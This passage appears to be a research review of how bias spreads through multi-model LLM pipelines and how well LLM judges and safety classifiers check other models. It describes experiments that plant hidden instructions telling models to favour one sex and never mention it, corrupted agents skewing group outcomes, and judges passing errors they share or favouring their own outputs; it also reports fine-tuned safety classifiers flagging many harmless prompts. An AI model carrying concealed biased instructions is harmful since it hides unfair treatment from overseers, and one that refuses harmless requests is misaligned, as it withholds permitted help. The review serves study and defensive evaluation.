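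Taking the absolute size of the gap adds a further distortion, because chance differences in either direction count as bias. With a standard error of 0.036, a model that treated the sexes alike would still show an average gap of about 0.03. Reversals are also lost, since a group that went from favouring men by five points to favouring women by five would show no change. Morla and colleagues dealt with a related problem by submitting identical files repeatedly and measuring how much the scores varied. Madigan and colleagues report no such baseline and note that repeating their simulations is expensive.

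The prompts also differed. A single model was told to answer true or false without providing reasoning, while a model in a discussion had to give a reason. Some of the ten models reason before answering whatever the prompt contains, but for the rest, part of the change may come from writing out reasons rather than from discussion with other models. A fairer comparison would let the single models give reasons too, and would add a simple majority vote among them to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of combining answers.

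The credit results are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Its summary gives a median fall of 80% in the true-positive gap for both the income and credit tasks, but the credit figure can't be right, because the largest fall in the full credit results is 58%. The researchers seem to have summarised the income results twice. When recalculated from the full credit results, the median fall in the accuracy gap is about 9%, and the other medians range from a 3% fall to no change. The researchers also report that the precision gap rose in both tasks, but the credit data don't show this rise.

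The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper draws, but still a useful one. Discussion widened the gaps in some groups and narrowed them in others, and the direction depended on which measure and which member were used for comparison. A bank that had tested its three models separately would not know the gap in their joint decisions. A sample of 488 people is too small to determine whether discussion itself creates bias that no member had.

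### Planting a bias and following it

Experimenters who plant a known bias can measure its effect by comparing the results with those of the same pipeline without it. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, used records of secondary-school students to predict who would fail a final exam. They gave some of the models a hidden instruction. In one version, the model was to give female students "strongly more favorable consideration" in borderline cases and never mention this in its output. Another version favoured male students.

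They tested three pipelines:

- A single prediction model estimates each student's chance of failing.
- An explanation model first summarises patterns in the data, and the prediction model reads its summary.
- A conventional statistical predictor, trained on past students' records, makes its own estimate alongside the prediction model's. If the two agree on pass or fail, the predictor's estimate stands. If they disagree, a judge decides after reading the student's record, the explanation and both estimates.

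In each run, one general model played every role, with a different prompt for each. The researchers repeated the runs with five models and fine-tuned none of them. Only the statistical predictor was trained on the students' data, and it has no prompt where an instruction could be planted.

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues define Favor Bias Strength. Let b be the share of a group predicted to fail without the planted instruction and r the share with it. For a favoured group f and the other group o,

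FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_o − b_o)

Suppose the clean pipeline predicts failure for 40% of female students and 45% of male students. After someone plants an instruction favouring female students, the figures become 30% and 50%. Then FBS = (0.40 − 0.30) + (0.50 − 0.45) = 0.15. Of this, 0.10 comes from leniency towards female students and 0.05 from harshness towards male students. Zero means the instruction didn't change the gap between the groups, and a negative value means it shifted the gap in favour of male students.

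The same number is the change in the gap between the two failure rates, which grew here from 5 points to 20. FBS therefore doesn't show whether the starting point was fair. If the clean pipeline had been too harsh on female students, a shift with a positive FBS could even bring it closer to demographic parity. And if the statistical predictor had learned a bias from past records, that bias would already be in the baseline, so FBS wouldn't measure it.

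### What the predictor and the judge prevented

The following results are for the mathematics students and the instruction favouring female students. The three-model pipeline consists of the explanation, prediction and judge models.

| Model | Biased prediction model, two-model pipeline | Biased prediction model, three-model pipeline | Sum of three separate biases, three-model pipeline | All three biased, three-model pipeline |
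|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.476 | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.183 | 0.044 | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Average | 0.205 | 0.054 | 0.153 | 0.157 |

When one prediction model was biased, adding the predictor and an unbiased judge cut the average FBS by 74%, from 0.205 to 0.054. The reduction ranged from 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84% for Gemini 3. The agreement rule provides this protection because a biased prediction model can change a result only by disagreeing with the predictor, and its estimate then goes to a judge that has no instruction to favour anyone.

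Biasing the judge as well removes much of that protection. When the explanation and prediction models were biased but the judge wasn't, the average FBS was 0.087, 61% below its level in the two-model pipeline with both models biased. When the judge was biased too, the average rose to 0.157, 30% below that level.

The mechanism is clearest in the results for Gemini 3. A biased judge alone had almost no effect (0.008), because it decided only the cases in which the other two estimates happened to conflict. The effect was 0.141 when the explanation and prediction models were biased, and 0.366 when all three were. According to Wu and colleagues, the biased models upstream created more disagreements with the predictor, which gave the biased judge more cases to decide.

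The researchers make a stronger claim in their abstract, that a system in which every model is biased can be more biased than the sum of its parts. In the table, this holds for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 but not for the other three models, and the two averages are nearly equal. The excess for GPT-5.4 is 0.033, well within the experiment's uncertainty, so Gemini 3 is the only clear case. In the data on students of Portuguese, the joint effect exceeds the sum for three of the five models, but never by a clear margin. In the two-model pipeline, the researchers describe the combined effect as less than the sum.

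The mathematics dataset has 395 students, and the researchers kept a fifth of them, about 79, for testing. If half of those were female, one changed prediction would move FBS by about 0.025, so several of the smaller entries in the table correspond to changed predictions for one or two students. The average reduction of 74% is more trustworthy than any single entry because all five models showed a reduction.

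The direction of the planted bias also mattered. In the single-model pipeline, the instruction favouring female students had the larger effect for all five models on the mathematics data (0.246 on average, against 0.095 for the instruction favouring male students). On the Portuguese data, the instruction favouring male students had the larger effect for all five. An auditor who planted a bias in only one direction could therefore underestimate how strongly such instructions can affect the pipeline.

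The planted instruction is obvious in the prompts, but it forbids the models from mentioning it, so someone who reads only their stated reasons might miss it.

### How stereotypes spread through a group

In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) tracked when a stereotyped answer first appears in a discussion and which models copy it. They took 1,100 questions from BBQ and 1,508 each from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, three collections of stereotypes. Every question offers two stereotyped answers and a version of "unknown", which is always correct. One question asks who got really drunk at an office outing but gives no evidence.

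Usually four copies of one general-purpose model answered each question, then read one another's answers and revised their own for up to four rounds. None was fine-tuned for the task. Prompts assigned the copies a style of discussion (cooperative, debating or competitive) and, in some runs, a social group to represent. The researchers call a conversation robust if no copy gives a stereotyped answer at the end. For GPT-4.1 mini on BBQ, the shares of robust conversations were as follows:

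| | Copies represent groups in conflict | Copies have no group |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 86.4% | 93.1% |
| Four, cooperative | 84.3% | 93.1% |
| Four, debating | 77.6% | 92.8% |
| Four, competitive | 26.7% | 86.5% |

Without group identities, cooperation and debate made almost no difference. The sharp drop to 26.7% occurred only when models were given a group to represent and told to advocate for that group's answer. This shows a risk of role prompts more than of checking, and a bank has no reason to ask its judge to represent one sex against the other.

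The measure also puts groups at a disadvantage, because one stereotyped answer out of four makes the whole conversation fail. If one copy alone avoids stereotypes 86.4% of the time, four copies that never communicated and erred independently would all avoid them only 56% of the time (0.864⁴). Copies that always erred together would stay at 86.4%. The cooperative and debating groups scored between these limits, so their lower scores don't show that conversation made their answers worse. The competitive groups scored 26.7%, well below both limits, so conversation did make their answers worse.

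Nguyen and colleagues also varied which models could read which others' answers. Five copies of Llama 3.1 70B, cooperating but representing groups in conflict, gave robust results in 70.7% of conversations when every copy could read all the others' answers. The share rose to 80.8% when the copies were arranged in layers, 82.9% in a star around one central copy, and 83.9% in a chain. The order was the same for GPT-4o mini, with shares from 81.8% to 86.9%. When fewer models read a stereotyped answer, it has fewer chances to influence the others.

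Their abstract gives three rates, all of them maxima from particular settings:

- Emergence reached 70%. This is the share of conversations in which the first stereotyped answer appears in a given round.
- Propagation exceeded 80%. This is the share of models that switch to a stereotyped answer someone has already given, out of those that could.
- Amplification exceeded threefold. This is the number of stereotyped answers in a round divided by the number at the start.

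Emergence and propagation peaked in the first round of discussion and then fell quickly, while amplification mostly stayed at its first-round level. Interrupting the spread would therefore require acting early. But amplification has the same weakness as the proportional changes in the income experiment, because it depends on the starting level. GPT-4o mini more than doubled its stereotyped answers in cooperative and debating groups. Its amplification was lower in competitive groups, even though they ended with more stereotypes overall, because they had started with more and had less room to multiply them.

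The researchers also instructed one or more models to favour a group no matter what. Teams of GPT-4o mini models resisted this fairly well, but two corrupted models out of sixteen noticeably weakened teams of Llama 3.1 8B models. Warning the other models to watch for manipulation helped less than adding more models with no group to represent.

### A reviewer in the chain

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested a group in which one member had the job of criticising the rest, unlike the groups described so far. They took 70 scenarios, such as a visa decision, from Anthropic's discrimination test Discrim-Eval and gave each three candidates who differed in age, sex and race. Four general models, given role prompts but not fine-tuned, worked in a chain. Each read the scenario and the reasons given by the models before it, and gave each candidate a percentage preference,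 with the three adding up to 100%.

The measure of bias is the Gini coefficient, which is zero for an even split and rises as one candidate takes more of the total. A split of 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.267, and 70%, 20% and 10% scores 0.400. The score usually rose along the chain. In one version, the third model was a "reflector" that critically re-evaluated the earlier judgments. It lowered the score slightly for some of the eight models tested, but the score rose again at the summariser that followed. The reflector had no lasting effect because it could only add its view to the file, and a later model could ignore it.

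Mixing models didn't stop the rise either. In a fully connected layout, the final score was 2.04 times the first model's score when every model was GPT-4o mini, 1.20 times when every model was DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 times when the two were mixed.

A rising Gini coefficient means that the models' preferences are getting stronger, which can happen without any gap between groups. If the models strongly preferred a man in half the scenarios and a woman in the other half, the score would be high even though they favoured neither sex overall. The prompt also told the models to consider age, race and gender, and gave them little else to base a choice on. Li and colleagues counted the final choices of one chain and found that it favoured younger people, women and Black people. That count is better evidence of group bias than the Gini scores, but it covers only one model and 70 choices.

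In their clearest example, they added a sentence to a visa scenario stating that young people in society often accomplish innovative achievements. The first model in the chain, previously balanced, then strongly favoured the youngest candidate and cited the sentence. The later models treated its reasoning as confirmation and favoured that candidate even more. In a loan pipeline, a remark in the generator's draft that self-employed people often have irregular incomes could influence a critic in much the same way.

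### Groups that vote and approvers that block

All four research teams recommend testing the whole system, and the evidence supports this recommendation even where their larger claims are weak. Tests of single models would have missed the fall in the true-positive gap, the way Gemini 3's planted biases reinforced one another, and the collapse of the competitive groups. The proofs about combining fair classifiers had already shown that such surprises can happen.

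The experiments give much less reason to think that adding checkers generally makes bias worse. Morla and colleagues expected disparities to grow as they asked for more elaborate deliberation, but didn't find this in 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage by four general models. The effects that passed their statistical tests were all in hiring and were small, at most about a third of the variation between identical calls. White men's names got the lowest scores. However, their most elaborate deliberation was only simulated, with one model playing both an advocate and a sceptical reviewer in a single call.

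None of these designs has an approver like the one in the courier's pipeline. The models in the income and credit groups are equals who talk until they agree, so one that objects can either persuade the others or give in. An approver doesn't have to agree with the other models, so it can hold back the refusal letter because none of the letter's reasons cites a figure from the file. It could still pick up the other models' bias by reading their reasons.

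The judge in the exam pipeline comes closest to an approver, since its verdict is final. But it rules only on disagreements, it has to predict an outcome where an approver would apply a rule, and it runs on the same model as the other agents. Its success with one biased agent also depended on an outside predictor that indicated where to look, so a bank that copied the judge without the predictor would have no grounds to expect a 74% cut.

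An approver can also hold a letter, an outcome that the experiments don't record because their systems always end in a decision. Suppose it holds 5% of the letters to one group and 15% of the letters to another, and a loan officer then settles every held case correctly. The approval rates could be equal, but the second group would still wait for an officer three times as often.

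## Measurements of how independent the checkers are

An approver protects the courier only if it catches mistakes that the earlier models missed. If the generator and the approver both fail to count a self-employed person's deposits as income, the wrongful refusal is issued with both models in agreement. Researchers have measured how often models fail together, and whether judges are lenient towards their own answers or those of related models. Unless stated otherwise, the studies described here prompted general models without fine-tuning them.

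### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. If each is 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on another 1%. A measure of shared failure has to subtract this expected agreement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do so with a measure they call CAPA:

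κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the agreement observed between two models and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. The result is 0 if the models agree as often as independent ones would, positive if they agree more often and negative if they agree less often.

An older measure, error consistency, has the same form but counts any two wrong answers as agreement. CAPA requires the two answers to match. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, where the older measure uses only the model's top choice. For multiple-choice questions,

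c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), summed over the options o

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

where p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the correct option and n is the number of options. The last term is the chance that two independent models pick the same wrong option, assuming that they spread their mistakes evenly.

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence and each gets 80 right. The agreement expected from their accuracy alone is c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653. If both are right on 70 questions and give the same wrong answer on 8, the observed agreement c_obs is 0.78 and κ is about 0.37. If they give the same wrong answer on only 3, κ falls to about 0.22.

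One weakness of the formula is that it gives an independent model the same chance of failing on every question. Some questions are hard for almost every model, so even two unrelated models would probably score above zero.

### Nine judges on MMLU-Pro

Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. They took 8,707 questions that make sense without answer options from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 subjects. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how similar it was to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

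All nine judge models passed more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and the share of answers passed. Some of this correlation could reflect answer quality, because weak models tend both to differ from capable judges and to give worse answers. With multiple-choice accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had higher multiple-choice accuracy (51% against 41%).

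Shared mistakes may be enough to explain this apparent favouritism. A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, regardless of its source.

### Why a judge overrates weaker models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards that include base and fine-tuned models. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing randomly among three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. These baselines are too low, since a tempting wrong option attracts unrelated models too. But two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's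 palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

They then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A model gains credit under this key when it makes the same mistake as the judge, and loses credit when it is right and the judge is wrong:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

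In this invented example, the judge gets 70 of 100 questions right.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 68 |
| Model right, judge wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Same wrong answer | 15 | 5 |
| All other questions | 35 | 5 |
| True accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Judged accuracy | 60% | 73% |

The weaker model makes many mistakes that the judge can share, and it is rarely right where the judge is wrong. The stronger model often is, but the judge gives it no credit for those answers. The judge therefore reduces a 40-point gap between the two models to 13 points. Kim and colleagues found this pattern for every judge, and some of the largest overestimates were for models from the judge's own company.

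If a bank pairs a new generator with an older, cheaper judge, the judge could therefore reject good drafts. The effect may be smaller in a real pipeline, because a judge that reads the generator's reasons can sometimes recognise a right answer it would not have found itself. Bad reasons can also lead it to accept a wrong answer.

Both research teams found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. A pipeline can still let fewer errors through as its models improve, even if the checker catches a smaller share of mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Both fail on 7.2% of cases, and the second model catches 64% of the first one's mistakes. If their successors are each wrong on 5% of cases with a correlation of 0.6, both fail on only 3.1%, but the second model catches 38% of the first one's mistakes.

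Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a person misjudged a résumé, all the models would seem to err in the same direction. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Weak applicants should rank low everywhere, so part of this exclusion is deserved. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has a poor chance of being accepted by another.

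### Favouritism or a failure to see the fault

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested three models for it on news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They fine-tuned some of the models to change how well those models recognised their own summaries, and found that self-preference rose with recognition. Such results are hard to interpret because a model that writes better summaries than the others ought to prefer its own.

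Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a January paper, looked only at cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. Voting for its own answer is then an error, but perhaps an innocent one, since the judge has already done badly on that question. As a control, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival. The self-preference that remains is

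P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for the other model's losing answer)

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. When the news-summary tests were repeated, the effect reversed. GPT-4 gave 47% to 49% of its votes to its own summaries when GPT-5 had judged them inferior, but 18 to 23 percentage points more to other models' inferior summaries. The effect remained in some other tests. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points more than the control, though on only 58 questions.

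The 89.6% figure makes little difference to the courier, because a bad letter goes out whether the judge favours its own work or can't see the fault. But it does affect the choice of remedy. If the judge can't see the fault, a better-informed judge might help, whereas giving the same judge another model's drafts to check won't.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether precise criteria stop judges from favouring their own outputs. Twelve judges marked outputs against requirements that a program could verify, such as a ban on commas or a test that computer code must pass. The researchers measured how often each judge marked failed requirements as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. On coding, this ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the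 twelve judges, and for GPT-5 it was 20. On simpler instructions, such as the ban on commas, it was significantly above 1 for only two.

Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing outputs that the twelve judges found about equally hard to mark. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands and was zero in the easiest. This control is looser than replacing the answer to a single question, because GPT-5's own failures are all on problems it got wrong, while other models' failures include problems GPT-5 can solve. The ratio may partly measure how hard it is for a model to detect a bug that it has just written.

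### Labels, families and a shared taste

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. They then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the others. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they dropped two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

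An average near zero can hide judges with opposite leanings, and a version of the analysis that let judges differ found large differences between them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found leanings in both directions. It tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured the alternatives and three were close to neutral. The paper's baseline corrects for judges that change their choice when the order of the answers changes, but not for a style that most judges would like or dislike, so authorship may not explain all of these leanings.

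Labels had a clearer effect. Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", regardless of who had made it. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, while who had actually made it had no detectable effect on the score. In a smaller test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility.

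Judges can also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open families compare pairs of answers, none of which the judge itself had written. To separate bias from answer quality, the researchers kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers would confuse bias with quality. By that measure Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had almost none, but Qwen also wrote the best answers in the set and Yi the worst.

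Adding human verdicts on quality for a subset of the pairs barely changed the estimated effect. The judges could predict text from their own family more easily, word by word, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%, so familiar wording may partly explain it. The judges were also unreliable, picking a different winner in 55% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

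*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) and found no detectable preference among models for their own text. In the experiment, five models chose between human-written descriptions of products, research papers and films and descriptions written by the same five models. Żatuchin separated the general appeal of each writer's text from each chooser's general liking for model-written text, then tested whether models chose their own text more often than these two effects predicted. They chose it 1.9 percentage points more often than predicted (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), but the data could reliably reveal only a difference of about 3.4 points or more. None of the five models was released after 2024. Żatuchin declares a business interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

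The five models did share a preference for text written by models. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

Newer models showed a large preference for their own answers in medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers. All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. In simulated conversations with patients, the preference was about half as large.

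Comparing ranks for the same answer controls for differences in quality, but not for differences in medical opinion. A model that favors a certain drug will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly. Żatuchin makes a similar point about an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which the text a model had written also agreed with what it had learned in training. In the product descriptions, every writer worked from the same facts, so there was much less to disagree about.

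This difference may explain much of the dispute. There is only weak evidence that judges favour their own writing merely because they wrote it, but much better evidence that they pass answers containing their own mistakes. Passing those mistakes is enough to undermine a checking pipeline.

### What the remedies achieve

Choosing a judge from another family is the easiest remedy and should avoid the lift of 3 to 8 points that Awuni and colleagues measured, but it does less to reduce shared mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' Helm data, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2.2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies, on a base of about 60%. In their Hugging Face data, the difference was 6.6 points, on a base of about 40%. A builder would learn more by running several possible judges on labelled cases and measuring how far their mistakes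 overlap with the generator's. Low overlap is useful only if the judge is accurate, since a bad judge can also have low overlap by making different mistakes.

Mixed panels also help less than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items each had labels from 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

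k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges like them could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Difficult items explained little of this. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.06.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two related datasets the best judge beat the panel. However, finding the best judge requires labelled cases. For a builder who has none, a panel is still a sensible choice, because the average judge scored about 67.5%.

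In the tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote by a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, giving one candidate a judge from its own family changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

Hiding authorship is easy, and the label experiment suggests that builders should at least avoid telling a judge that a draft is its own. Revealing model names seems to matter less. Self-preference fell by only 0.09 places when Ansari and colleagues did so. Attempts to disguise the style of an answer have had mixed results. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it returned when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly. Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style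 cut self-preference by a third to a half in *Beyond the Surface* (2025). Hiding authorship or style does not correct a false belief that the judge shares with the model that wrote the answer.

Changing the judge's instructions can also reduce bias. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority of the five verdicts. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average. Asking judges to reason step by step was less dependable. Roytburg and colleagues found that it increased self-preference in some Qwen models.

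Calibration against human-labelled cases leaves the judge unchanged and corrects the conclusions that people draw from its verdicts. Suppose a labelled sample shows that a judge passes 90% of sound letters and 30% of faulty ones. If it passes 78% of new letters, the share s that is really sound satisfies

0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.78

which gives s = 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a bias-corrected estimate for noisy verdicts, with confidence intervals. Such a correction improves an estimated average, but it can't identify which letters are faulty. It also requires a steady supply of labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the labels needed by more than half.

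A bank would have to calibrate its judge separately for each group. If the judge passes 50% of the faulty letters to group B, the same 78% pass rate means that only 70% of group B's letters are sound, but a single correction for all groups would report 80%. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which calibrates a judge on human preferences, warns that smaller calibration errors within groups do not guarantee fairness, and that the method may not protect groups missing from the labelled data.

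### The missing test on fairness

None of these studies tested a remedy on judgements of fairness. Their judges mostly marked exam answers, code, medical advice and general writing. The résumé ratings come closest to judgements of fairness, but they measured how well people suited jobs and did not compare demographic groups. The eight GPT and Claude configurations that Parziale and colleagues tested did judge fairness, but there were no human labels to check their verdicts against.

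These remedies may work less well for fairness. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference in judging medical advice was greater when a criterion described a fault rather than a merit, and on subjective themes such as communication. Many fairness guidelines describe faults and call for subjective judgement. Judges' shared preference for model-written text could also cause unfairness if a judge reads applicants' supporting letters and only some applicants used a chatbot to write theirs.

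A direct test would be practical. People could label pairs of letters as equal or unequal treatment, and judges from several model families could label the same pairs. The testers could then calculate the correlation between the judges' errors separately for each group, which would show whether the judges tend to make the same mistakes for only one group.

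## What fine-tuning does to a checker

When a general-purpose judge shares the generator's mistakes, a builder can train a specialist on the cases that judge gets wrong. Training greatly improves performance on cases like those in the training data, but it can worsen performance on others. A test on familiar cases won't reveal those losses.

### Training a judge or a safety classifier

A specialist judge learns from labelled verdicts, such as compliance officers' decisions on past letters. A safety classifier is a checker that learns in the same way to label text as safe or unsafe. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a typical method for training a safety classifier to monitor companion chatbots. It starts with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta had already fine-tuned, and trains low-rank adapters on 16,846 examples. Training took about 30 minutes on eight processors. The resulting classifier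 outputs a verdict and, for unsafe text, one of 13 categories of harm.

A checker can be trained on a written policy in two ways. Llama Guard 3 learned 14 predefined policies, according to *GSPR* (2025), so its standard is in its weights. Other builders put the policy in the input, so that the model learns to apply whatever rules it is given. *AdaGuard* (2026) made its training examples from the reasoning and verdict that a larger "teacher" model wrote for each policy. With the policy in the input, a bank could change a rule without retraining the classifier, provided that the classifier uses the text of the rule.

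Many judges compare two answers instead of labelling one. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained such judges on mathematics problems with known answers. Each example contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. GPT-4o compared them and explained its choice, and the researchers separated its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. Their most successful method trained the judge to imitate the correct verdicts and to prefer them to the incorrect ones.

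### The gains

Singh and colleagues gave credit only when a judge picked the right answer in both possible orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives scores before and after training on about 70,000 examples.

| Base model | Questions from training, new answers | New questions | New questions, answers from stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 63.4% | 30.8% → 58.5% | 27.8% → 55.3% |
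| Ministral 8B | 33.9% → 61.4% | 33.8% → 56.7% | 29.1% → 53.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 41.0% → 76.9% | 40.8% → 71.4% | 38.0% → 65.2% |

Each judge scored more than 20 points higher in every column than the same model did before training, a comparison many studies lack. Part of the gain comes from greater consistency, since a judge gets no credit if its choice changes with the order of the answers.

The trained judges did about five points worse on new questions than on familiar ones. The untrained models showed almost no such difference, so the trained judges' extra points on familiar questions probably come from having seen those questions in training. A bank shouldn't count on those extra points, because every loan application is a new question.

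Singh and colleagues also conclude that trained judges do poorly on answers from newer, stronger models, but the table supports this less clearly. Mistral's score fell by 6.2 points on those answers after training, compared with 2.7 before it. The two smaller judges lost about as much before training as after, which suggests that the stronger models' answers are harder to judge whether or not the judge has been trained. Retraining on those answers raised scores by 4 to 8 points, so a bank that replaces its generator has a reason to retrain its judge too.

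Fine-tuning can also let a small model check prompts at least about as well as a much larger one. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models with 400 million weights on 29,095 prompts that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Before training, these models did no better than chance. Afterwards they averaged 78.0% to 84.6% across the two kinds of prompt. A general model about twenty times larger, which was given instructions but not fine-tuned, scored 76.8% to 78.9%.

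In one experiment, training an adapter to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7%, while a fixed, meaningless sentence of similar length didn't help. The reasons helped during training, but in use they can't affect the verdict because the model writes the verdict first. They agreed with the verdicts 97.6% of the time, but this agreement doesn't make the checker transparent, because it doesn't show why the model reached those verdicts.

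### Losses outside the training data

The same small classifiers did much worse than the large model on prompts unlike their training data.

| | Trained small models | Large model with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt | 78.0–84.6% | 76.8–78.9% |
| Accuracy on a test that includes disguised harmful requests | 54.5–69.6% | 73.2–77.9% |
| Harmless but harmful-looking prompts flagged as unsafe | 27–66% | 2–3% |

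A bank with such a classifier might block many acceptable letters because they contain alarming words such as "fraud" or "default". Raising the threshold for a flag wouldn't fix this. Alderete and colleagues took the classifiers that output a score and set their thresholds so that they caught as many toxic prompts as the large model. Those classifiers still flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless prompts as the large model did.

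The large model differs in size and family and may have been trained on the test prompts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but it does show what a builder choosing between the two would get. Some of the small models also varied by 13 to 18 points (one standard deviation) in how often they flagged harmless prompts between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, but by only about 1.5 points in accuracy on familiar prompts. Two specialists could therefore score equally well in the builder's own test and behave very differently in use.

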